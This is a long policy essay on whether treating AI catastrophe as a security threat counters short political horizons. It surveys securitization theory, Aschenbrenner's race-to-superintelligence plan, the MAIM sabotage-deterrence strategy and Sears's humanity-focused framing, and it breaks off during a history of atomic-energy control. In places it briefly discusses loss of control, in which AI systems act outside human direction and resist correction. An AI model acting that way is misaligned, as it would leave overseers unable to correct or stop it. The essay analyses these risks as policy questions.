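# Treating AI Catastrophe as a Security Threat: Does It Overcome Short Political Horizons?

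## Short political horizons and the theory of securitization

AI catastrophe is very large, possibly irreversible harm from advanced artificial intelligence, up to human extinction. People might cause it by misusing AI, for instance to build a weapon. It might also come from a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. No government has experienced either kind of catastrophe, and elected governments tend to give little weight to disasters that are unlikely to happen before the next election.

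Nuclear war is an exception. For decades, governments have treated it as a matter of security and spent heavily on deterring an attack and on continuity of government, meaning plans that keep a state's essential functions running after a catastrophe. Some people who worry about AI conclude that governments would take AI catastrophe just as seriously if they saw it as a security threat. Others expect this to backfire by encouraging racing, in which a country speeds up AI development to stay ahead of a rival and accepts less safety than it would otherwise choose. Both views assume something about what happens when an issue becomes a security issue, a process that scholars of international relations have studied since the late 1980s under the name of securitization.

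### Why rare disasters get little weight

A short political horizon is office-holders' tendency to discount costs and benefits that come after they leave office. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − 0.99^T, or 3.9% over a four-year term and 39.5% over fifty years. A government that considers only its own term therefore takes into account about a tenth of the fifty-year risk.

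Ordinary economic discounting, which counts a loss next year as slightly less than the same loss today, has a milder effect than ignoring everything after the current term. At 3% a year, the fifty-year risk shrinks to the equivalent of a 22% chance of the loss today, and the risk within one term shrinks to 3.7%. A government that discounts at this rate over all fifty years still counts nearly six times as much risk as one that stops at the end of its term, so most of the neglect in this example comes from the cut-off.

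The 1% figure and the assumption that it stays the same from year to year are only illustrations. If the chance of AI catastrophe rises as systems improve, more of the risk could fall within the terms of current officeholders, and short political horizons would matter less.

Elections are the usual explanation for the cut-off. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across 3,141 American counties between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. More than $7 of that saving came within a single election cycle, so even a president who cared only about the next election could have shown voters a benefit. Short time horizons are therefore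 only part of the problem. Healy and Malhotra suggest several other reasons. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness mostly buys public goods. Journalists cover dramatic rescues more readily than flood protection, and nobody can observe the damage that preparedness prevents.

Political scientists often conclude that voters do not want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute this in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). They surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. When respondents had to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). A majority still supported prevention when the questions mentioned higher taxes, and ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. Gilens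 and colleagues think that voters may hear much less about prevention than about relief, which follows a newsworthy event. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

The two studies can be reconciled. Voters may want prevention but fail to reward it because they never learn who paid for it. If so, a campaign to get governments to prepare for AI catastrophe would need to focus on officials' beliefs and on publicity at least as much as on voters' values. It is quite uncertain whether this explanation applies to AI, though, because the surveys dealt with weather and disease, which most respondents have either lived through or watched on the news.

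A disaster with no precedent is even easier to neglect. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, contrasts such risks with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource but can learn from experience to cooperate. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of his argument from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, lists an "unavailability heuristic" among the causes of neglect. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and here they have none. Mass numbing makes this worse, since concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. Underdeterrence also contributes, because the prospect of a lawsuit means little if the disaster would leave nobody able to sue.

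People sometimes overreact to unlikely dangers, however. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Cass Sunstein found that people tend to disregard how unlikely a risk is when it triggers strong emotions. He drew on experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and on public reactions to anthrax and abandoned waste dumps. Sunstein thought governments could use this tendency to draw attention to risks that deserve it, but he also wanted institutions to guard against policies built on unfounded fear. A one-in-a-hundred danger can get almost no attention or far too much, depending largely on whether people can picture it.

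### The Copenhagen School

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Ole Wæver, a peace researcher in Copenhagen, first worked out the idea in a 1989 paper. His 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* starts from the observation that some utterances are themselves acts, such as making a bet or naming a ship. A state representative who calls a development a security problem also performs an act, claiming "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

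That claim has force because, Wæver reasons, a state's other questions become irrelevant if it stops existing as a sovereign unit, so it must deal with threats to its existence first. This reasoning is very different from the arithmetic above, which lets a finance ministry weigh a 3.9% chance of disaster against the cost of new hospitals. An official who accepts that the state's survival is at stake has a reason not to make that comparison at all.

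Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde developed the idea into a full theory in *Security* (1998). They and the scholars who follow them are known as the Copenhagen School. In their account, a securitizing actor tells an audience that something threatens the survival of a referent object and asks the audience to accept extraordinary measures in response. This attempt is called a securitizing move, and it succeeds only if the audience accepts it. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, gives President Barack Obama's 16 September 2014 speech on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as a clear example.

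| Part of the theory | Meaning | The Ebola speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securitizing actor | Whoever presents the issue as a threat to survival | President Obama |
| Threat | What the actor presents as dangerous | The epidemic, and the panic and state collapse that might follow it |
| Referent object | What the actor presents as needing protection | Regional and global security, including people whom the virus would never infect |
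| Audience | Those whose acceptance the actor needs | Chiefly the American public |
| Extraordinary measures | Actions that normal political rules would not allow or would not give priority | A military command centre in Liberia under an American major general |

The case fits well, though not perfectly. Obama compared the command centre to the American response after the Haiti earthquake, so the measure had a precedent, and it is hard to say which normal rule it broke. It counts as extraordinary mainly because it gave an epidemic on another continent a priority and a form of organization that epidemics do not usually get. The curfews and lockdowns of the Covid-19 pandemic are stronger examples, though some governments held back even then. Baele and Thomson point out that Sweden avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility.

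A researcher also cannot tell from the speech alone whether the audience accepted its claim. This is a general weakness of the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, call the audience one of its least developed concepts. Buzan and colleagues require only that the claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and do not explain how to measure it. A researcher could treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees.

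A securitizing move may also have several audiences. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, which distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair, then prime minister, did not persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to go to war. A securitizing move about AI might likewise persuade a few legislators and officials but not most voters, or persuade voters but not the people who write budgets.

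Iraq also shows that securitization theory implies little about whether a threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had stocks of weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but the stocks did not exist. This was still a successful securitization, because the theory describes how issues gain priority and leaves open whether they deserve it. Some scholars have tried to add a standard for judging that. Baele and Thomson mention Rita Floyd's "just securitization theory", a set of criteria a securitization must meet to be morally right. But nobody can infer from securitization theory alone whether AI catastrophe ought to have the priority of a security threat.

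### The Paris School

The timing of the Ebola speech fits poorly with a theory built on speeches. Obama told the audience that two months earlier he had directed his team to make the epidemic a national security priority, so officials were already working on it when the public heard the claim.

Scholars of the Paris School hold that bureaucratic routine does more than speeches to make something a security matter. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010) describes a "field" of security professionals: police forces, armies, customs and border services, intelligence agencies and the private companies that work for them. These organizations share know-how and habits, and they compete for resources and authority. They sort people and events into the dangerous and the harmless through their everyday work, often without any talk of emergency. *Security Practices* argues that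 the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to what politicians say and too little to the conditions that give their words any effect.

Balzacq and colleagues' main example is the blurring of police work and soldiering in Western countries since the 1970s. Police forces went abroad to fight terrorism and organized crime, and armies took on tasks at home. They attribute this less to a dramatic change in crime or violence than to struggles between agencies over who does what. They also doubt that things return to normal after the supposed emergency, because by then the agencies have reorganized around their new tasks.

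This disagreement affects what would count as evidence that AI is being securitized. A Copenhagen scholar would look for a public claim about survival, an audience that accepted it and a measure that the acceptance made possible. A Paris scholar would look at which agencies had hired AI specialists, what they had bought and whose responsibilities they had taken over, and might find securitization well under way before any leader gave a speech. In practice the two approaches overlap, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka warn that few scholars fit neatly into one school. Still, the Paris account suggests a risk in using a security framing, because agencies are likely to approach a new problem with the tools they already have. An agency that has always guarded secrets from foreign spies may well treat AI as another secret to guard, whatever the original speech was about.

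### Humanity, ordinary politics and risk

Most securitizing moves are made on behalf of a state or nation. Macrosecuritization has a larger referent object, such as a civilization or all of humanity. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver 2009) explains that the Copenhagen School had expected most securitization to happen between states and similar groups because they can easily present each other as threats. Someone who speaks for the whole world has more trouble finding an audience. Nathan Sears later coined the term macrosecuritization failure for cases where a credible warning of a threat to humanity does not lead to a sufficient response from states.

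AI catastrophe could be framed as a threat to the nation, often from a rival's use of AI, or as a threat to all of humanity from the technology itself. Because states so readily see each other as threats, an audience may hear the national framing even when the speaker intended the humanity one.

Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary debate and law, and Wæver generally prefers it to securitization. His example is the easing of tension between East and West in Cold War Europe. Western governments tried to persuade the communist regimes to stop treating so many kinds of contact with the West as threats to their survival and to handle them as normal politics.

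Olaf Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, identifies another possibility, which he calls riskification. This means managing an issue as a long-term risk, without naming an enemy or declaring an emergency. In Corry's terms, a threat is a direct cause of harm to be defended against, while a risk concerns the conditions that make harm possible. A government that treats AI as a threat might try to stop a particular hostile group from getting a particular system, while one that treats it as a risk might require every developer to test systems before release and keep that rule for decades.

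Riskification complicates the case for a security framing because it promises a long view without emergency measures. Governments may also end up practising it anyway. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* describes a climate debate full of talk of crisis and apocalypse that has rarely led to extraordinary measures. Governments have mostly responded with piecemeal, technocratic solutions like those risk managers use. Apocalyptic language alone does not reliably produce emergency politics, and there is no obvious reason why AI should be different.

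### Three channels

Researchers have begun to apply the theory to AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, treats narratives of existential risk from AI as securitizing moves that mobilize political attention, institutional authority and regulatory resources. The study also finds that securitization theory offers limited insight into what different governments then do with the threat. Attention, authority and resources are worth considering separately, because a security framing could secure one without the others.

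Suppose the earlier disaster, with its 1% annual chance, would cause a loss of 100 units, and a programme costing 10 units now would remove the danger. Over fifty years the expected loss is 39.5 units, well above the programme's cost. Over one four-year term it is only 3.9 units, so a government that looks no further will turn the programme down. A security framing might change that decision in any of three ways.

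**Perceived stakes.** The framing may lead officials and voters to see the loss as larger, or to ignore its probability, as Sunstein describes. In the example, a government with a four-year horizon would need to see the loss as a little over two and a half times as large before it bought the programme. This channel depends on persuasion, and the climate debate suggests that people can accept that the stakes are very high without accepting much else.

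Framing AI catastrophe as a security threat may move decisions from elected politicians to institutions that expect to be around for longer, such as armed forces, intelligence services and permanent agencies. An institution that looked eleven years ahead would pay for the programme without changing its estimate of the loss or the odds. There is some evidence that security framings shift work in this direction. Baele and Thomson summarize research by Stefan Elbe, which found that securitizing HIV/AIDS pushed responses away from civil society and toward military and intelligence organizations. Elbe saw this as a drawback because those organizations can override patients' civil liberties.

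It is less clear whether such institutions take a longer view when they handle an emergency. Critics of climate securitization, whom Baele and Thomson also cite, object that traditional security measures tend to be short-term and to hinder international cooperation. An agency with a fifty-year mandate can still spend most of its time on immediate crises. For this channel to work, the institution would have to plan over the length of its mandate, and whether institutions do so is a question more for the historical record than for theory.

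Framing AI catastrophe as a security threat may exempt spending on it from ordinary trade-offs, so that nobody compares the 10 units with the 3.9, or with the hospitals. Wæver's argument about survival provides the justification, and Elbe found in research on HIV/AIDS that securitization could unlock resources. The exemption would make the length of the political horizon almost irrelevant, but it would also remove the comparison that might reveal a bad programme. If officials accepted a project as necessary for security, it could be protected even if it did nothing to prevent AI catastrophe. A larger security budget for AI would therefore not in itself show that anyone was safer.

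## The case for treating AI catastrophe as a national security threat

The two best-known versions of the national security framing both expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, could overpower every other state. But they recommend nearly opposite policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to reach superintelligence first, with a long enough lead to make it safe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that trying to gain such a lead would endanger every state, including the one that tried, and they want rivals to deter any attempt by threatening sabotage.

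### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. Most of its security argument is in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, which starts with military power. Superintelligence would give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, who Aschenbrenner thinks could make a century of progress in weapons in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had technology twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided advantage, and might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

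Aschenbrenner also thought China could compete. In 2024 its models were no better than those of second-tier American companies, but he expected Beijing to mobilize once it understood what was at stake. Over the previous decade China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could probably build the largest data centres faster. It could also steal what it lacked. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that the United States would soon lose its advantage this way.

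So far this is a conventional argument for winning an arms race. Aschenbrenner connects it to AI catastrophe by proposing to use the lead to make AI safer. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow. Engineers might then have to stop for six months to make sure they could still control the systems, or move much of their computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so Aschenbrenner expects it to keep racing whatever the warning signs.

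He doubts that a treaty could provide the same amount of time. Governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see the value of building it first, and either side could break an agreement by secretly starting an intelligence explosion. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s avoided this problem because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building some more would have gained either side very little. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to cheat could threaten everybody.

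In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will lead some form of project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He thinks this could happen without outright nationalization, with the leading laboratories and cloud computing companies more or less voluntarily joining a venture that works with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

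Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge for several reasons. A private company probably cannot protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. Democratic governments control armed forces, and he thinks a company's chief executive should not command superintelligence any more than a nuclear arsenal. He also thinks regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion, when someone would have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous evidence as the situation changed weekly.

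Close allies would take part under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The plan would offer China and other adversaries an international agreement once it was clear that the United States was going to win the race to superintelligence. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. This offer is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power.

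Aschenbrenner's argument is an unusually complete securitizing move in the Copenhagen School's terms. He calls AGI "an existential challenge for the national security of the United States" and asks for measures well outside normal politics, including constant monitoring of researchers and limits on their freedom to leave. The referent object, or the thing to be protected, is the United States and its democratic allies, which is partly why Gideon Futerman thinks the essays endanger humanity.

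Aschenbrenner expects governments to act late on AI, and does not claim that a security framing would make them far-sighted. They acted late over Covid-19, when Congress went within weeks from doing almost nothing to spending more than 10% of GDP. The Manhattan Project also began slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not start until December 1941. On this account, governments act only once a danger is close enough to fall within their short political horizons. If AI follows the same pattern, they may have very little time to prepare. Aschenbrenner warns that if a government steps in only at the end, spies will already have taken the model weights.

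### Whether anyone would spend the lead

The plan depends on the leader slowing down when it matters, but nothing in it obliges the leader to do so. If a lead of a few months might decide a war, as Aschenbrenner argues, officials have a reason to hold on to every month, and they would rarely know how long their lead was. He imagines a case in which the alignment measurements look ambiguous and someone suggests delaying the next training run by three months, but officials then receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner does not say what the officials should do.

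Aschenbrenner replies that private companies would do worse. Competing laboratories cannot safely slow down unless they all agree to, whereas a merged project has no domestic rival and answers to a single chain of command. He would also have the Senate confirm key officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president did not know about. A merged project is a reasonable answer to competition between American companies, but it does much less about competition with China, which is a large part of the reason for the project. Aschenbrenner also admits he is not confident that a government project would handle such decisions competently.

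Officials who take up this idea may leave out part of it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the programme's purpose as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States could slow down, but the stated purpose doesn't include that. A single recommendation is weak evidence of how a real project would behave, but it suggests that racing wins political support more easily than pausing does.

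Others reply that safety measures would barely reduce America's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain. If so, the American government could take many precautions without first getting two years ahead, and would have less reason to hurry. The argument is more plausible for testing rules than for a six-month halt in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would by definition delay development by six months.

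Aschenbrenner's argument could also help cause the race it describes, if Chinese leaders read it and draw the same conclusions. Richard Hanania hints at this worry in the title of his response, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, but he treats better security at AI laboratories as an easy improvement. A government can stop spies from copying model weights whether or not it races to build superintelligence, so someone could accept Aschenbrenner's advice on security and reject the rest.

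By late 2026 several of Aschenbrenner's predictions had come true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* profile that lists AI infrastructure spending that rivals the American defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, and AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. His essays put superintelligence at about 2030, but he now expects it in 2028, according to an investor letter that Dina (2026) describes in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. He runs a hedge fund that bets on these forecasts, so he has a financial interest in them. The new date also makes his plan harder to carry out. He wanted the government to understand the situation a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, and if superintelligence arrives in 2028, most of that time has already passed.

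### *Superintelligence Strategy* and mutual assured AI malfunction

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China lets the United States build a decisive lead and then accepts a deal. He knows that China might not, and predicts that states will have a strong incentive to disable a rival's data centres before the rival pulls away. That incentive is the starting point of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data.

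They reason that if one state alone had superintelligence, its rivals could not rely on its promises. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who defend the strategy against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful intentions. They think the most plausible route to such a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. People would supervise very little of this work, so it could also plausibly lead to loss of control. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and so do the allies of the state that runs it.

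**Deterrence** is the first part of the strategy. States in this position are likely to threaten to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to act before its rival's project is complete, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Because the threat is to act early, MAIM does not require forces that could survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

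MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to want to sabotage such projects anyway, and fear that without preparation they will do it in a panic. They propose a ladder of responses that starts with mild ones, talks about which activities would provoke which response, and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. They think a project that nobody could disrupt would be especially dangerous, because a state that had lost hope of disrupting it might choose preventive war. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the United States to defend its data centres against sabotage and outright attack.

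**Nonproliferation** deals with terrorists and other rogue actors, who are much harder to deter than states. Governments would try to prevent them from getting dangerous AI capabilities by tracking advanced AI chips, somewhat as they track nuclear material, and by protecting model weights from theft. Developers would also build safeguards into their models. The United States and China share an interest in this, since a terrorist group with an AI-designed disease could harm either country.

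**Competitiveness** means that states should keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, for instance by making more chips at home to depend less on Taiwan. The strategy discourages states from competing to automate AI research, but it does not call for a general halt to AI development, and states can still compete over chips, drones and economic growth.

This is still a national framing, because each state acts to protect itself. But it gives a government a selfish reason to limit its ambitions, since a bid for dominance would provoke its rivals. Aschenbrenner's version offers no comparable reason for restraint until the United States has won.

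### Whether rivals could detect a project and agree on a trigger

Deterrence usually requires a red line, meaning a clearly stated action that will bring a response, and a credible commitment to respond. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford compares MAIM with mutual assured destruction, where the red line is a nuclear attack, while superintelligence has no red line as obvious.

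Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line and that red lines need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not specified how destructive, yet no rival has brought down the power grid. But an intelligence recursion would be harder to detect than a national blackout, which everybody would notice on the day it happened. The recursion would probably emerge gradually, as researchers who used AI for some of their work came to use it for nearly all of it. It would also happen inside a building, where a foreign government could estimate the number of chips without knowing how much of the research people were directing.

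Frontier projects are hard to hide because they need enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja also think security at most laboratories is lax enough for well-resourced states to find out what they are doing. Being easy to watch helps deterrence, but the nonproliferation part of the strategy would have laboratories tighten their security, making them harder for rivals to watch. Inspections could ease this conflict by letting rivals check what a data centre is doing without giving them the model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja describe work on such methods as early but promising, so for now the strategy relies largely on spying.

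Even good intelligence might arrive too late. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. Earlier red lines would allow more time to respond, but more ordinary research would cross them.

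Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, is that a state loses its superintelligence programme if it gives in to the threat of sabotage, and loses little more if it ignores the threat. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to a state, an attempt to build it uses resources worth 10, and only sabotage would make the attempt fail. If sabotage merely ends the programme, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90%. If sabotage would also bring a loss of 50 units, perhaps because the dispute escalates, the state should give up once the chance is above 60%.

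Hendrycks and Khoja do expect further difficulties for a state determined to continue. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would give rivals grounds for stronger measures. They add that MAIM could be useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence, because a threat aimed at the riskiest methods would encourage the state to use safer ones. This is plausible, but it is a more modest claim than the "assured" in MAIM's name suggests.

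Sabotage might also start a war. Rehman and colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early, and the critic Jason Ross Arnold adds that a sudden jump in capability could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but say the race for superintelligence creates them with or without MAIM. Their reply works only if states would resort to sabotage even without MAIM. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by Oscar Delaney, breaks the argument into separate claims, starting with what China will expect if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If Chinese leaders doubt that superintelligence would threaten their survival, they have little motive for sabotage. A public American doctrine that treats superintelligence as a cause for attack might then create the danger it is supposed to manage.

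Wildeford and Delaney, along with Abecassis, suspect that governments may lack the foresight to consider such drastic measures in time. This problem of short political horizons threatens the deterrence strategy as much as it threatens any plan for prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many US security analysts already understand the stakes, and that people should assume Chinese analysts do too.

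In September 2025, Hendrycks was still defending MAIM as the best option available. A year later, in *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) also warned that some utilitarians inside AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. He presents this as a threat to humanity, and it comes from within companies rather than from a foreign state, so his argument has moved somewhat beyond the national framing. Wang left Scale AI in 2025 to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. This is compatible with the strategy's support for competitiveness, but it gives him a stake in how governments treat such projects.

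### The argument from political feasibility

A national security framing may also be easier to put into practice. A civilian AI regulator with real powers would probably need a new law, a budget, specialist staff and enough support to survive a change of government. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already have money and staff, and American politicians of both parties regularly vote to fund them. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that part of these agencies' job is to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. The work could therefore begin without first persuading voters to care about a distant disaster.

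AI companies may be unable to protect their model weights from well-resourced attackers without government help, according to a RAND finding cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. AI companies also have their own reasons to like part of the national security argument. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. American companies are likely to resist a policy less if it treats them as national assets than if it treats them mainly as a source of danger.

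The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's centre, promotes *Superintelligence Strategy* as the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. The group is not neutral, but the claim is believable for some of the strategy. Security agencies already guard military secrets and watch foreign weapons programmes, so they can help to guard model weights and watch foreign data centres. It is much harder to imagine them leaving American data centres open to disruption, letting Chinese inspectors in, or halting a successful project for six months because of unusual alignment measurements. Yet both plans rely on steps like these to prevent a catastrophe. The feasibility argument therefore supports secrecy and competition more strongly than restraint, as the Paris School's work on bureaucratic habits would suggest. Anton Leicht is among the critics who would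 rather keep AI risk in ordinary politics.

Defenders of a security framing can point out that defence ministries have learned restraint before. In 1988 the Pentagon set up an agency to inspect Soviet missile sites and escort Soviet inspectors around American ones. But it was carrying out a treaty that political leaders had already signed, and the nuclear arms race had begun about four decades earlier. Aschenbrenner's timetable for AI would allow far less time.

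A more recent proposal from RAND is meant to avoid a choice between the two plans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes it as a "Freedom of Action" strategy. Since nobody knows how superintelligence will develop, the United States should spend money now to keep its options open. It would learn to monitor frontier AI at home and abroad, develop ways to verify possible agreements, overhaul its security institutions and write plans for a crisis. The stated aims are American geopolitical advantage and humanity's survival. Security agencies could take on much of this work, but the proposal also calls for regulatory expertise, wider public understanding of AI and help for a society that AI is disrupting. Those tasks would still need civilian institutions, which are difficult to create and fund.

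## The case for naming humanity, not the nation, as what must be protected

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree about strategy, but both ask a state to act for its own protection. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, thought this focus on national protection helped explain why governments had dealt so poorly with earlier threats to humanity. He wanted to keep the urgency of security politics but use it to protect humanity rather than the nation. He defended his dissertation on the subject in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023) and died the following March, so others have had to answer most of the objections to it.

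### Existential security and great-power consensus

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a security policy to protect humankind as a whole from human-made threats that could bring down civilization or cause human extinction. He found the existing approaches inadequate because human security protects individual citizens and national security protects the state, usually by arming it and balancing the power of its rivals. He thought the national approach could even make threats to humanity worse. He preferred mutual restraint, resilience and planning across generations.

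In theory, naming humanity as what must be protected deals directly with short political horizons. Sears's dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), examines why states so seldom do this. No world government exists to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers decide between them whether a warning leads to action. Extraordinary measures become possible only if they agree that something threatens everyone, so even a well-founded warning fails when they disagree.

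According to Sears, a humanity framing competes with a national one inside each government. Which one wins depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups can influence officials, and what leaders believe about the threat. The national framing usually wins, and leaders then fear rival states more than the technology.

An example with invented numbers shows why consensus matters so much here. Suppose two powers can each build a dangerous technology, and each programme adds a risk of catastrophe equivalent to a loss of 20 units for each country. A country that builds alone gains 10 units from its advantage, while its rival loses 50. These effects cancel out if both build. A country does better to refrain if its rival refrains, because building would bring a gain of 10 and a risk of 20. If the rival builds, the country does better to build too, because it loses 40 that way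 and would lose 70 by refraining. Two countries that both see the risk this way can keep an agreement as long as each trusts the other to keep it.

Suppose one government puts the risk at only 5 units. It does better by building, whether or not its rival builds, and the rival, expecting this, builds too. A government would refrain on its own only if it put the risk above 50 units. Below that level, persuading one great power achieves little until the other is persuaded too.

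Sears examined ten attempts to present something as a threat to humanity and counted four as full or partial successes. He studied three of the ten closely: atomic energy, biological weapons and AI.

| Case | Outcome in Sears's account | What states did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Talks at the United Nations collapsed and an arms race followed |
| Nuclear proliferation | Full or partial success | Most countries joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and built no bombs |
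| Biological weapons | Full or partial success | A 1972 convention banned them, without inspections |
| Ozone hole | Full or partial success | The 1987 Montreal Protocol led countries to phase out the chemicals responsible |
| Nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause | Full or partial success | The superpowers agreed large cuts in their arsenals some years after scientists' warnings of 1983 |
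| Global warming | Failure | The 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | The great powers had agreed no binding limits when Sears wrote |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Many parliaments declared an emergency, but few took emergency measures |
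| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Governments fully met none of the 20 global targets they had set for 2020 |

The verdict on AI is several years old and predates the US-China talks of 2026.

### The attempt to control atomic energy

Physicists who worked on the American atomic bomb began worrying about its political consequences before they knew it would work. In the Jeffries Report of 1944, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton, James Franck and others accepted a "moral responsibility" to inform the public and to work for international supervision of atomic energy, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project scientists believed the way we get out alive is world government*. That year the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. In June 1945 a committee under Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms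 race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. In the Copenhagen School's terms, these were securitizing moves on behalf of humanity. But wartime secrecy limited their audience to a few officials, who were focused on winning the war.

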